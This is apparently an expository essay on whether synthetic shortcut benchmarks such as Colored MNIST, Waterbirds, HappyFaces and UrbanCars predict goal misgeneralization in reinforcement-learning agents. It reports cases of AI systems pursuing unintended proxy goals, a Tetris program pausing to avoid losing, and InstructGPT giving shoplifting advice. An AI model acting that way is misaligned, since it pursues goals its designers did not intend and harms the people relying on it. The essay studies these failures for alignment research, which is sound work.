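# Do synthetic shortcut benchmarks predict real goal misgeneralization?

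## Shortcuts, wrong goals and three meanings of "predict"

A shortcut benchmark is a dataset in which an easy but unintended feature predicts the right answer during training and stops doing so at test time. Researchers use such datasets mainly to compare ways of training image and text classifiers. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI agent trained on a correct reward stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The two problems look alike, and some researchers hope that the methods that do best on shortcut benchmarks will also keep agents pursuing the intended goal.

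### A classifier and its shortcut

Consider a program that labels photographs "cow" or "camel", the running example of Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Its developers show it labelled photographs and adjust its parameters, written θ, until its answers match the labels. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average error over the n training examples:

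minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The formula doesn't require a rule to use the animal in the photograph. If the cows in the training photographs mostly stand on grass and the camels mostly on sand, a rule that reads only the background also achieves a low average loss. The background is a spurious correlation, or shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but can stop predicting it later, and that the designer did not intend the rule to use.

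The correlation is complete when the shortcut and the intended feature agree on every labelled training example. In the version Lee and colleagues describe, all the cows are on grass and all the camels are on sand, so a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background both score perfectly. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would distinguish the two classifiers, which more photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand could not do.

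An incomplete correlation leaves a few such photographs in the training set. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs: 475 cows on grass, 475 camels on sand, 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. Each of these four combinations of label and shortcut value is a group. The background rule is right on 95% of the photographs but wrong on every cow on sand. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore 0%, a failure that the average hides. The gap is smaller in real networks. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that ERM reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group on Waterbirds, a constructed dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds.

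When the correlation is complete, the groups that would expose a shortcut are missing from the training data and from any test set drawn in the same way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) accordingly defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one. Only an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, such as photographs of cows on beaches, can reveal it. Experimenters design some OOD data, while other OOD data come from natural shifts, which are changes between training and test data that nobody constructed for the purpose. A new hospital is one example. The paper describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token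 visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

### An agent and its goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions one after another. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. The reward is a number it receives for what happens, and training changes the policy to raise the total reward. A proxy goal is an unintended goal that earns the agent as much reward in training as the intended one.

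Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition most later work starts from. An agent trained on a reward function R enters a changed environment. It now earns little reward, because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward function R′. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, put this into symbols. Let E be the set of training environments and E′ the set of test environments. Write π for the agent's policy and πᴿ for a policy that maximizes the expected value of R. Goal misgeneralization occurs if there is some R′ such that

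on E: π ≈ πᴿ′ ≈ πᴿ

on E′: π ≈ πᴿ′ ≉ πᴿ

The agent behaves like a maximizer of R′ everywhere, while a maximizer of R would behave the same way only in the training environments. In the game CoinRun, for example, R rewards collecting a coin, and R′ would reward reaching the right-hand end of the level. In training, the coin is always at that end.

These two lines rely on an observer being able to recognize maximizing behaviour. Langosco and colleagues address this in their formal definition by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did. Either τ came from an "agent", a policy directed at some reward function, or it came from a "device", a policy that was not optimized for anything. p_agt(τ) is the probability of τ averaged over possible reward functions, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over possible devices. A policy has misgeneralized its goal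 if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is also larger on average than p_dev(τ).

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the reason for the second condition. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it was often paired with a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down at test time, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they instead paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the bot and incurred repeated penalties, scoring far below a random policy. Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting,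 meaning that it could learn to do the task with a little tuning, though they call this definition of capability provisional.

The reward in that experiment was correct throughout, whereas in specification gaming the reward is wrong and the agent does what it favours. Geirhos and colleagues mention a Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can be present at once, and it may be impossible to tell from behaviour which one is responsible. For example, InstructGPT, a language model tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to shoplift. Shah and colleagues suspected that its training had contained few harmful questions, so that "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" earned much the same reward. But the people rating its answers had been told to put helpfulness above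 harmlessness. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the feedback was at fault, and Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation was correct.

The cow classifier and the sphere-visiting agent were both trained on data that do not determine which rule is intended. In the framework of Shah and colleagues, two parameter settings both score well in training but behave differently at test time. Which one training produces depends on chance and on inductive bias (the assumptions built into the architecture, the data and the training procedure).

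Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define something close to groups for agents. They call a training environment non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. In a distinguishing environment, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls well short on the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing environments in training. An α of zero corresponds to a complete spurious correlation, and a small α to the 50 odd photographs out of 1,000. They prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1, training gets within ε of the best possible average return, and α is at most ε, then a policy that pursues the proxy can count as a successful result of training. The arithmetic is the same as for the cow photographs, since total failure on a share α of cases lowers the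 average by at most α.

The likeness is limited because a classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next, whereas an agent acts over many steps and changes what it will see. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a grid world collected apples, which earned reward, and shields, which earned none but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so shields were worth having. In test episodes of 200 steps, the monsters were often all dead after a while, but the agent kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. The researchers had only let the game run longer, and the agent's own success produced the unfamiliar situation, which can't happen with a fixed set of test photographs.

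The other difference is that errors on a two-class dataset make it hard to tell whether a model is competent. The only wrong answer for a cow on sand is "camel", which is also the answer the background rule gives. A confused model and one that consistently relies on the shortcut therefore make the same errors, but at different rates, since guessing gets half of the group right and the background rule gets none of it right. A worst-group accuracy of 60% could reflect either problem or a mix of both. Langosco and colleagues similarly write that capability failures and goal failures are hard to separate in supervised learning, whereas in reinforcement learning capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to understanding what it rewards.

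Researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" differently. Shah and colleagues apply it to image shortcuts, and say that a wolf classifier that responded to snow had the goal of detecting snow. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat shortcut learning as a similar but separate problem, and reserve goal misgeneralization for shortcuts in the reward function an agent seems to follow. The label matters little, because calling the snow detector goal misgeneralization gives no reason to expect that a method that fixes such classifiers will work on agents.

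### Three claims about a future system

Suppose ERM follows the background on some benchmark and a rival method does not. A reader might draw any of three conclusions about an agent that someone will train later:

- (a) it will follow a shortcut;
- (b) it will follow this particular feature;
- (c) this particular remedy will work best on it.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

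Whether a system will follow a shortcut depends partly on whether its training offers one. Benchmark designers plant the shortcut, so their results show what a model does when a strong shortcut is available, but are little evidence of how often ordinary training data contain one. Demonstrations with agents have the same limitation. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, and that the examples therefore provide little information about how likely it is in practice. The theorem on distinguishing environments proves that training can produce a proxy-seeking policy. It doesn't show how likely that is, because the outcome depends on inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out.

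Predicting the feature is harder still. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It could have fitted the training data using the object's shape, its size in white pixels or its position in the image, and it learned position. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut by design, so a different architecture would have learned a different feature from the same data. In a comparable test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Someone convinced beforehand that the agent would follow a single cue would still have had no grounds for predicting colour over shape, and the training reward was no help, since it fitted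 both.

Identifying the shortcut correctly also doesn't show which remedy will work. Sagawa and colleagues knew that gender predicted hair colour in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They tried group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss on the worst group, whereas ERM minimizes the average loss. With standard settings, both methods reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With a far stronger penalty on large parameter values, group DRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut, the stronger penalty did not help, but stopping training early did. Group DRO then reached 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM.

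For agents, a method could raise OOD performance in general and still make goal misgeneralization worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of reward. A better model of the world would make the agent less likely to blunder in new situations, but if its model of reward is biased, it would also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

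If planted shortcuts are much stronger than those in ordinary data, a benchmark will overstate how often systems fail, but it may still rank the remedies in the right order.

### Agreement with other tests and forecasts of outcomes

Psychologists have long asked whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and two of their terms also apply to benchmarks. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same thing, and predictive validity if its scores forecast an outcome measured separately. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe the usual procedure for predicting a criterion, which is to give people the test, measure the criterion independently for the same people, and compute the correlation.

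Shortcut benchmarks score training methods instead of people. To check convergent validity, researchers rank a set of methods by worst-group accuracy on two benchmarks and correlate the rankings. To check predictive validity for goal misgeneralization, they would train agents with the same methods, record how often each method's agents pursue a proxy goal, and correlate those rates with the benchmark's ranking. This procedure tests whether a benchmark can guide the choice of remedy. Researchers would need separate outcome measures to test whether it predicts that agents will follow a shortcut at all, and which one they will follow.

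How well benchmarks agree with each other is only loosely related to how well they predict the outcome. If two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62, so sharp disagreement means that at least one of them predicts poorly. However, two benchmarks can rank methods identically and both be useless for predicting the outcome.

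Recent work on language models suggests that neither property is safe to assume. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. Some benchmarks agreed more closely with others that shared their format than with others that shared their subject. Many shortcut datasets are built in similar ways, so they could agree for that reason alone.

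Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran two kinds of test on the same leaderboard and got opposite results. Four benchmarks of economically useful work did not form a separate factor, which suggests that they measure nothing distinct from general ability. Yet several factors together predicted scores on a held-out economic benchmark better than a single general factor did, at least with linear models, which fitted best. With tree-based models, the single factor predicted better. Zhu predicted one benchmark on the leaderboard from the others, whereas a study of goal misgeneralization has to predict how trained agents behave when the proxy and the intended goal diverge.

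## How the constructed datasets are built, and what they leave out

To build a shortcut benchmark, researchers usually take existing images, choose which feature counts as the answer, and add a second feature that predicts the answer in most or all of the training data. They then weaken or reverse that correlation in the test data. Before anyone trains a model, these choices determine how well each rule it could learn can score.

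### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into a two-class problem with a misleading colour:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
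3. Copy the final label into a colour bit, then flip the bit with probability p.
4. Colour the digit red if the bit is 1 and green if it is 0.

The data comes in three batches, called environments, which are made the same way except for the value of p. Two are for training and one is for testing.

A classifier that uses only the digit's shape can't exceed 75% accuracy in any environment, because step 2 makes the label disagree with the shape a quarter of the time. A classifier that answers 1 for red and 0 for green is right whenever step 3 didn't flip the colour bit, so its accuracy is 1 − p.

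| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip probability p | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Colour-only classifier | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape-only classifier | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In training, colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does, with an average accuracy of 85%. A network trained with ERM reached 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. No rule based only on colour and shape could average more than 85% in training, so the network had probably memorized some of the noisy labels. Its test score was a little above the 10% that colour alone would give, which suggests that it made slight use of shape. The same kind of network trained on greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test.

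The design depends on the label noise in step 2. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly and colour would not, so ERM would tend to learn shape. Little else about the images matters, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses the problem using just two bits per image, one for the digit's class and one for its colour.

Reversing the correlation at test time also makes failures easier to interpret. A model that has learned nothing scores about 50%, while one that follows colour scores 10%. If colour were uncorrelated with the label at test time, both would score about 50%.

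### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of the photographs in one dataset and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each class appear on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) gives the sizes of the four training groups, which add up to 4,795 images:

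| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In Waterbirds, 77% of the training images show landbirds. Waterbirds on land are rare both because there are few waterbirds and because most of them are shown on water, so low accuracy on this group may partly reflect the shortage of waterbirds. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which simply balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty of Waterbirds.

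In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each class appear on each background. Without this balance, the rare groups would have been too small for accurate measurement. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the sets only because they controlled how the images were made. They used the validation set to choose training settings, and they warn that this choice would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

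### HappyFaces

The company Aligned AI released HappyFaces as a benchmark for goal misgeneralization. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it. In the labelled training set, every smiling face has the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face has the word SAD.

Unlike Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, HappyFaces has no single intended answer. A developer with these labelled images might want a program that recognizes emotions or one that reads text, so entrants must produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. To make this possible, Aligned AI also supplies unlabelled images, some of which are "cross-type": smiling faces marked SAD or unsmiling faces marked HAPPY. The share of cross-type images, called the mix rate, varies between the unlabelled sets, and the algorithm may not be told which set it has. Aligned AI considers success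 more impressive at lower mix rates, because fewer images then separate the two features.

The score is the accuracy of the two classifiers, averaged over the four combinations of word and expression. Scores only mean something above 0.75. Suppose an entrant submits two identical classifiers that have learned the labelled data. On the half of the score that comes from matching images, both are right. On a cross-type image the word and the face call for opposite answers, so exactly one of the two classifiers is right, whatever they answer. The score is

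½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

even though the entrant has not separated the features at all. Guessing on the cross-type images gives the same score on average. If a pair of classifiers is right on all the matching images and scores 0.90, it is right only 80% of the time when the word and the face conflict.

### The settings a builder chooses

The three datasets differ in several settings, any of which their builders could have chosen differently.

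| Setting | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | HappyFaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two features' answers in training | Colour matches the label on 80% and 90% of images | Background matches the label on 95% | Word matches expression on 100% |
| Agreement at test time | 10% (reversed) | 50% | 50% |
| Ease of learning | Colour is simple; noise limits shape to 75% | Background is a broad scene; the bird is a pasted object | Word is more prominent than expression |
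| Number of planted shortcuts | One | One | One, whichever feature is unwanted |
| Extra information for the learner | Environment of each training image | Group of each training image, for methods that need it | Unlabelled images with some conflicts |

The strength of the correlation is easy to change. *AIM* (2025), for example, uses both the standard Waterbirds dataset and a version in which every training bird is on its matching background.

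Strength and ease of learning both affect which feature a model follows. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses this in a simplified linear model, where an input has one intended feature and several shortcuts. Each feature has a salience s, which is its weight in the vote for a label. When the intended feature is correct, the model answers correctly if

s(intended) + Σ s(shortcuts that agree with the label) − Σ s(shortcuts that disagree) > 0

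When training data is plentiful and noisy, a feature that agrees with the label on a share u of examples has salience log(u / (1 − u)). In Colored MNIST this gives about 1.10 for shape (u = 0.75) and 1.73 for colour (u = 0.85 on average), so the model follows colour whenever the two conflict. If the builders had flipped the colour in more than a quarter of training examples, the model would have followed shape.

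When every feature agrees with the label on every example, as in HappyFaces, the strength of the correlation can't determine which feature a network follows. In Alavi's model, a feature's salience is then the square of its magnitude in the input. A network that behaved this way would follow the larger cue, so the builder could change which cue it followed by resizing the lettering.

### Several shortcuts at once

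*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) criticizes most earlier work for assuming that there is only one shortcut, when real photographs contain many cues. Its dataset, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts. Each image shows a car pasted into a scene with another object beside it, and the task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. The shortcuts are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and the object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each matches the car's class in 95% of training images, independently of the other, so both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in only 0.25%.

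Li and colleagues trained models with ERM and with group DRO, which minimizes loss on the worst group. They gave group DRO labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost relative to its accuracy on data distributed like the training set.

| Training | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
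| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Models trained with group DRO and labels for only one shortcut relied less on that shortcut but much more on the other, which is the "Whac-A-Mole" effect in the paper's title. With labels for both shortcuts, group DRO improved on ERM in every column, though accuracy on training-like data fell from 97.6% to 91.6%.

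Alavi's voting rule explains how this can happen. Suppose the car has salience 1 and each shortcut has salience 1.5. When only the object is unusual, the total is 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1, and the model is right. If a method removes the background's influence, the total becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model is wrong because the background no longer offsets the misleading object. When both cues are unusual, removing the background raises the total from −2 to −0.5, but the model is still wrong. The rule also fits ERM's very large loss when both cues are unusual, because the car and one helpful shortcut can outweigh one misleading shortcut, but the car alone may not outweigh two.

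Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on particular groups. The UrbanCars results follow the same pattern. With labels for only one shortcut, group DRO did better than ERM on the worst group, the images where both cues were unusual, but did worse on another group. Li and colleagues report the three losses separately because someone looking only at worst-group accuracy would have seen an improvement.

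Methods that guess the shortcut labels had the same problem. One of them, EIIL, infers the groups from a model trained only briefly with ERM. When that model was trained for one pass through the data, EIIL's final classifier lost 4.2 points on unusual backgrounds and 24.7 on unusual objects; with two passes, it lost 21.5 and 6.8. ERM learns the background first and the object slightly later, so the number of passes determined which shortcut EIIL found.

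Adding shortcuts doesn't always lower performance further. *MiMu* (2025) reports cases where a model's performance with several shortcuts falls between its results with each one alone. It suggests that a weak shortcut may draw a model away from a strong one, but leaves the study of this interaction to later work.

### Spawrious and its many-to-many design

Lynch and colleagues object that Waterbirds pairs each class with one background, whereas in nature a group of classes may go with a group of backgrounds. They imagine two groups of animal species, one photographed in the tundra and forests of eastern Russia and the other by lakes and mountains in the west. In winter the two groups swap places.

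The Spawrious dataset contains 152,064 artificial photographs of four dog breeds in six kinds of location. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generated the pictures from prompts that specified the breed, fur, pose, location and time of day. A second model captioned the pictures, and the researchers kept only those whose captions contained key words such as "dog".

In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own training background, and all four breeds share another. In one training environment, 97% of each breed's images show the breed's own background and 3% show the shared one. In the other environment, the split is 87% and 13%. At test time, each breed appears only on a background that belonged to another breed in training, so a rule that relies on the background scores zero.

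In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds, the other two breeds share another two, and the pairs of breeds exchange backgrounds at test time. In the training data, the background narrows the answer from four breeds to two. A classifier can get every training image right by using the background to choose the pair and the dog's appearance to choose the breed within it. It then gets every test image wrong, even though it has learned to distinguish the two breeds in each pair.

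The four classes make errors more informative than they are in Waterbirds. On the hardest one-to-one split, the most common mistake by a model trained with ERM was labeling dachshunds as Labradors. The dachshunds in that test set stood on snow, which had been the Labradors' usual background in training. If the errors were unrelated to the background, there would be no particular reason to expect that wrong label over the others.

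Lynch and colleagues compared six training methods. All of them reached 98–99% on data like the training set, but on the hardest many-to-many split, with the larger of two networks, the best method scored 68.9% and ERM 58.7%. Group DRO had already reached 90.5% on the worst group in Waterbirds, which left little room to compare newer methods.

The difficulty levels of Spawrious are somewhat arbitrary. Lynch and colleagues searched at random for combinations of breeds and backgrounds and set the levels by how well ERM performed. They offer no theory of why one combination is harder than another. "Hard" therefore means hard for ERM, which may favour rival methods in a comparison. Spawrious also uses only backgrounds as shortcuts. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention that in ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, the labels stuck on hard discs are a shortcut, and these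 are part of the object rather than the background.

More realistic images only partly answer the complaint that constructed datasets are unrealistic. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes images blended by a generative model as more realistic than cut-and-paste ones such as those in Waterbirds. But the designer of a dataset with photorealistic bulldogs in jungles still chose the 97% correlation between breed and background. The same paper also uses CounterAnimals, a set of natural photographs with misleading backgrounds.

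### Information that practitioners lack

The builders of Waterbirds know every image's group because they chose the backgrounds, but a developer who collects photographs from the web usually lacks this information. Li and colleagues describe incomplete shortcut labels as typical outside constructed datasets, and UrbanCars shows how much damage a missing label can do.

Approximate labels may sometimes be enough. In CelebA, where gender predicts hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick. They also added four distracting attributes, such as glasses and smiling, so group DRO had to handle 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, about eight points lower than with the correct labels but far above ERM. However, lipstick is a close substitute for gender, and the researchers chose it because they already knew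 that gender was the shortcut.

People who build benchmarks also have tools that practitioners lack. Alavi's method, PEEL, searches for edits that change the model's output but not the right answer, such as replacing the background, and then retrains the model on edited images. One version could choose from a library of the operations used to build the benchmarks, and it beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. When a generative model produced the edits instead, PEEL still beat ERM on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the exact edits. Some of its success therefore depended on tools that exist only because someone constructed the data.

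Online commenters disagreed about how much HappyFaces entrants should use their own knowledge of the features. One person who wanted to run a hackathon on the dataset asked how to stop participants from cropping the images and training one classifier on the text and another on the face. The first reply suggested asking them not to cheat, since cropping relies on the participant's own knowledge of what the features are. Another commenter agreed that this would be bad form in a benchmark meant to test general abilities. But as the customer of a company selling a safety product, this commenter would want the product to contain as much knowledge of the problem as possible, and would call that ordinary safety engineering.

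Aligned AI accepted the point about engineers. It described HappyFaces as a toy model of a tool that would monitor a deployed system and help its engineers when features that used to occur together no longer do. Cropping is useless for that purpose, because the engineers would not know in advance which features would stop occurring together. A high score obtained by cropping would be good evidence that a product can sort these particular images, but almost no evidence that a method can find unexpected ambiguities.

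The builder of a dataset also decides what the right answer is. In Colored MNIST, colour is spurious only because Arjovsky and colleagues chose to reverse its correlation with the label in the test environment and leave shape alone. Alavi points out that two causal models can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature is stable, so no method can tell which one is stable without further information. HappyFaces requires classifiers for both features, so it doesn't favour one, but its builders still decided that there were two to find. One commenter proposed sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters, finding the two that match the labelled images, and deriving both classifiers from the result, which requires knowing that there are four combinations.

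### The case for construction

Pasting a bird onto a different background leaves the bird itself unchanged. In natural photographs, birds on water may also differ from birds on land in posture, distance and lighting, so a drop in accuracy could have several causes.

Constructing a dataset also lets researchers change one part of a problem while keeping the rest, which natural data rarely allow. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduces three variants of Colored MNIST that use the same digits and colours but link colour to the label in different ways. In one, colour depends on the label. In another, a hidden factor produces the link, and in the third, the link comes from selecting some combinations of digit and colour more often than others.

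Alavi used the same freedom to test the theory of multiple shortcuts. In simulations of the linear model, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of 19,200 changes in group accuracy. Alavi then trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut can be present or removed, which gives 16 combinations, and each can agree or disagree with the label, which gives another 16. Because software added the shortcuts, Alavi could train on every combination of removals and evaluate every group on the full test set. As predicted, accuracy fell in some groups, but worst-group accuracy did not fall.

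Some artificial shortcuts, such as the lettering in HappyFaces, also resemble real ones. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) describes text, markers and medical equipment in the corners of images in a large chest X-ray dataset. These could act as shortcuts if they correlate with the diagnosis.

Models can also learn shortcuts that a builder would be unlikely to plant. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) finds that image classifiers can rely on small sets of spatial frequencies, which people can't recognize by looking at the picture, as they could a watermark or a background. These shortcuts can even help on some OOD tests, so a good OOD score does not show that a model has avoided them. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly criticizes tests of remedies because they mainly confirm that a model avoids specific known shortcuts,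 when a model that has stopped using one may have switched to another that nobody is testing for.

Researchers can construct a test for a shortcut that arose naturally in the data. Li and colleagues noticed that many training photographs of cartons in ImageNet had a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of those in the validation set did. To measure the watermark's effect, they added a similar one to every validation image. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4% across all classes but rose by 40 percentage points on cartons.

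They also looked for the Whac-A-Mole effect in ImageNet, but found weaker evidence than in UrbanCars. When they retrained a network's last layer on images with altered textures, it relied less on texture, but the watermark now raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three photographs. Most of the other increases in reliance on a shortcut were below 20%, whereas on UrbanCars, methods with labels for one shortcut increased the loss from the other by 21% to 290%. The comparison is imperfect because most of the UrbanCars methods retrained the whole network. Even so, the effect may be severe on UrbanCars in good part because its builders set two strong correlations at 95%.

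## How the methods work, and what information each one needs

ERM learns from labelled examples alone. If a shortcut fits those examples at least as well as the intended feature, a method needs more information, or a lucky inductive bias, to learn the intended feature. Some methods use a record of where each example came from, and others use labels for the shortcut itself. Some look for the few training examples that contradict the shortcut, and others use unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be used.

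### Several labelled environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced together with Colored MNIST, relies on shortcuts varying in strength between sources of data. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, but look the same in both. Researchers ordinarily discard the information about which source each example came from. For example, MNIST's digits came from different writers under different conditions, and its compilers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures.

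IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns those features into an answer. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. The objective is

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

In Colored MNIST, the condition rules out a representation that contains only colour. If labels and colours are both coded as +1 and −1, the prediction of the label from colour with the lowest squared error is 0.6 times the colour in the environment where they agree 80% of the time, and 0.8 times the colour where they agree 90% of the time. No single multiplier is best in both environments. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in each environment, so its best multiplier is 0.5 in both.

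Because this constrained problem is hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues use a simpler version, IRMv1. It multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and adds a penalty if a small change in w would lower the loss in some environment:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for ERM. IRM's training accuracy was 70.8%, lower than ERM's, as expected for a model that ignores a useful but unstable cue.

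The penalty only checks whether rescaling the output would help, and some models that use colour pass this check. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example in which shape matches the label 90% of the time, and colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. When colour matches the label only 10% of the time, the loss is 0.18 for the invariant model, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the rescaling version of IRM. More training environments of this kind would not help, because the rescaling version's model passes the check in all of them. But all three models give the same yes-or-no answers, so they are equally accurate and differ only in confidence.

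IRM also needs enough training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which the input mixes stable features with unstable ones, whose link to the label varies between environments, and assumes unlimited data from each environment. If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best invariant classifier when there are more environments than unstable feature dimensions. With fewer, its solution relies on unstable features, and a classifier that uses only those features can even have a lower training loss than the invariant one. Colored MNIST has two training environments and one shortcut, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more unstable dimensions than environments. For non-linear mixtures, they prove that some classifier almost satisfies the IRM objective and looks invariant in training, yet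 behaves like ERM in environments that differ enough from the training ones. If the correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero.

IRM also needs the shortcut's strength to vary between training environments. If colour matched the label on every image in both environments, the best multiplier for colour would be 1 in each, so IRM would treat colour as invariant.

### Labels for every group

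Group labels give a method more direct information, because they identify the examples that contradict the shortcut. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, training could produce one of two rules: one that uses the background, or one that uses the animal and gets 8% of each group wrong because some animals are half hidden.

| Group | Photographs | Errors of background rule | Errors of animal rule |
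|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 0 | 38 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 0 | 38 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 80 (8%) |

If the loss is the error rate, ERM prefers the background rule, since 5% is less than 8%. Group DRO solves a different problem:

minimize over θ: the maximum over groups g of the average loss in g

The background rule gets 100% of its worst group wrong and the animal rule 8%, so group DRO prefers the animal rule.

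Reweighting, an older and simpler method, keeps the average but gives small groups more weight, usually by sampling every group equally often. In this example the background rule's weighted error becomes 50% and the animal rule's stays at 8%, so reweighting also prefers the animal rule. The difference is that reweighting fixes the weights in advance, whereas group DRO adjusts them during training. Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight q for each group, and when they draw an example from group g they update

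q(g) ← q(g) · exp(η · loss), then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1

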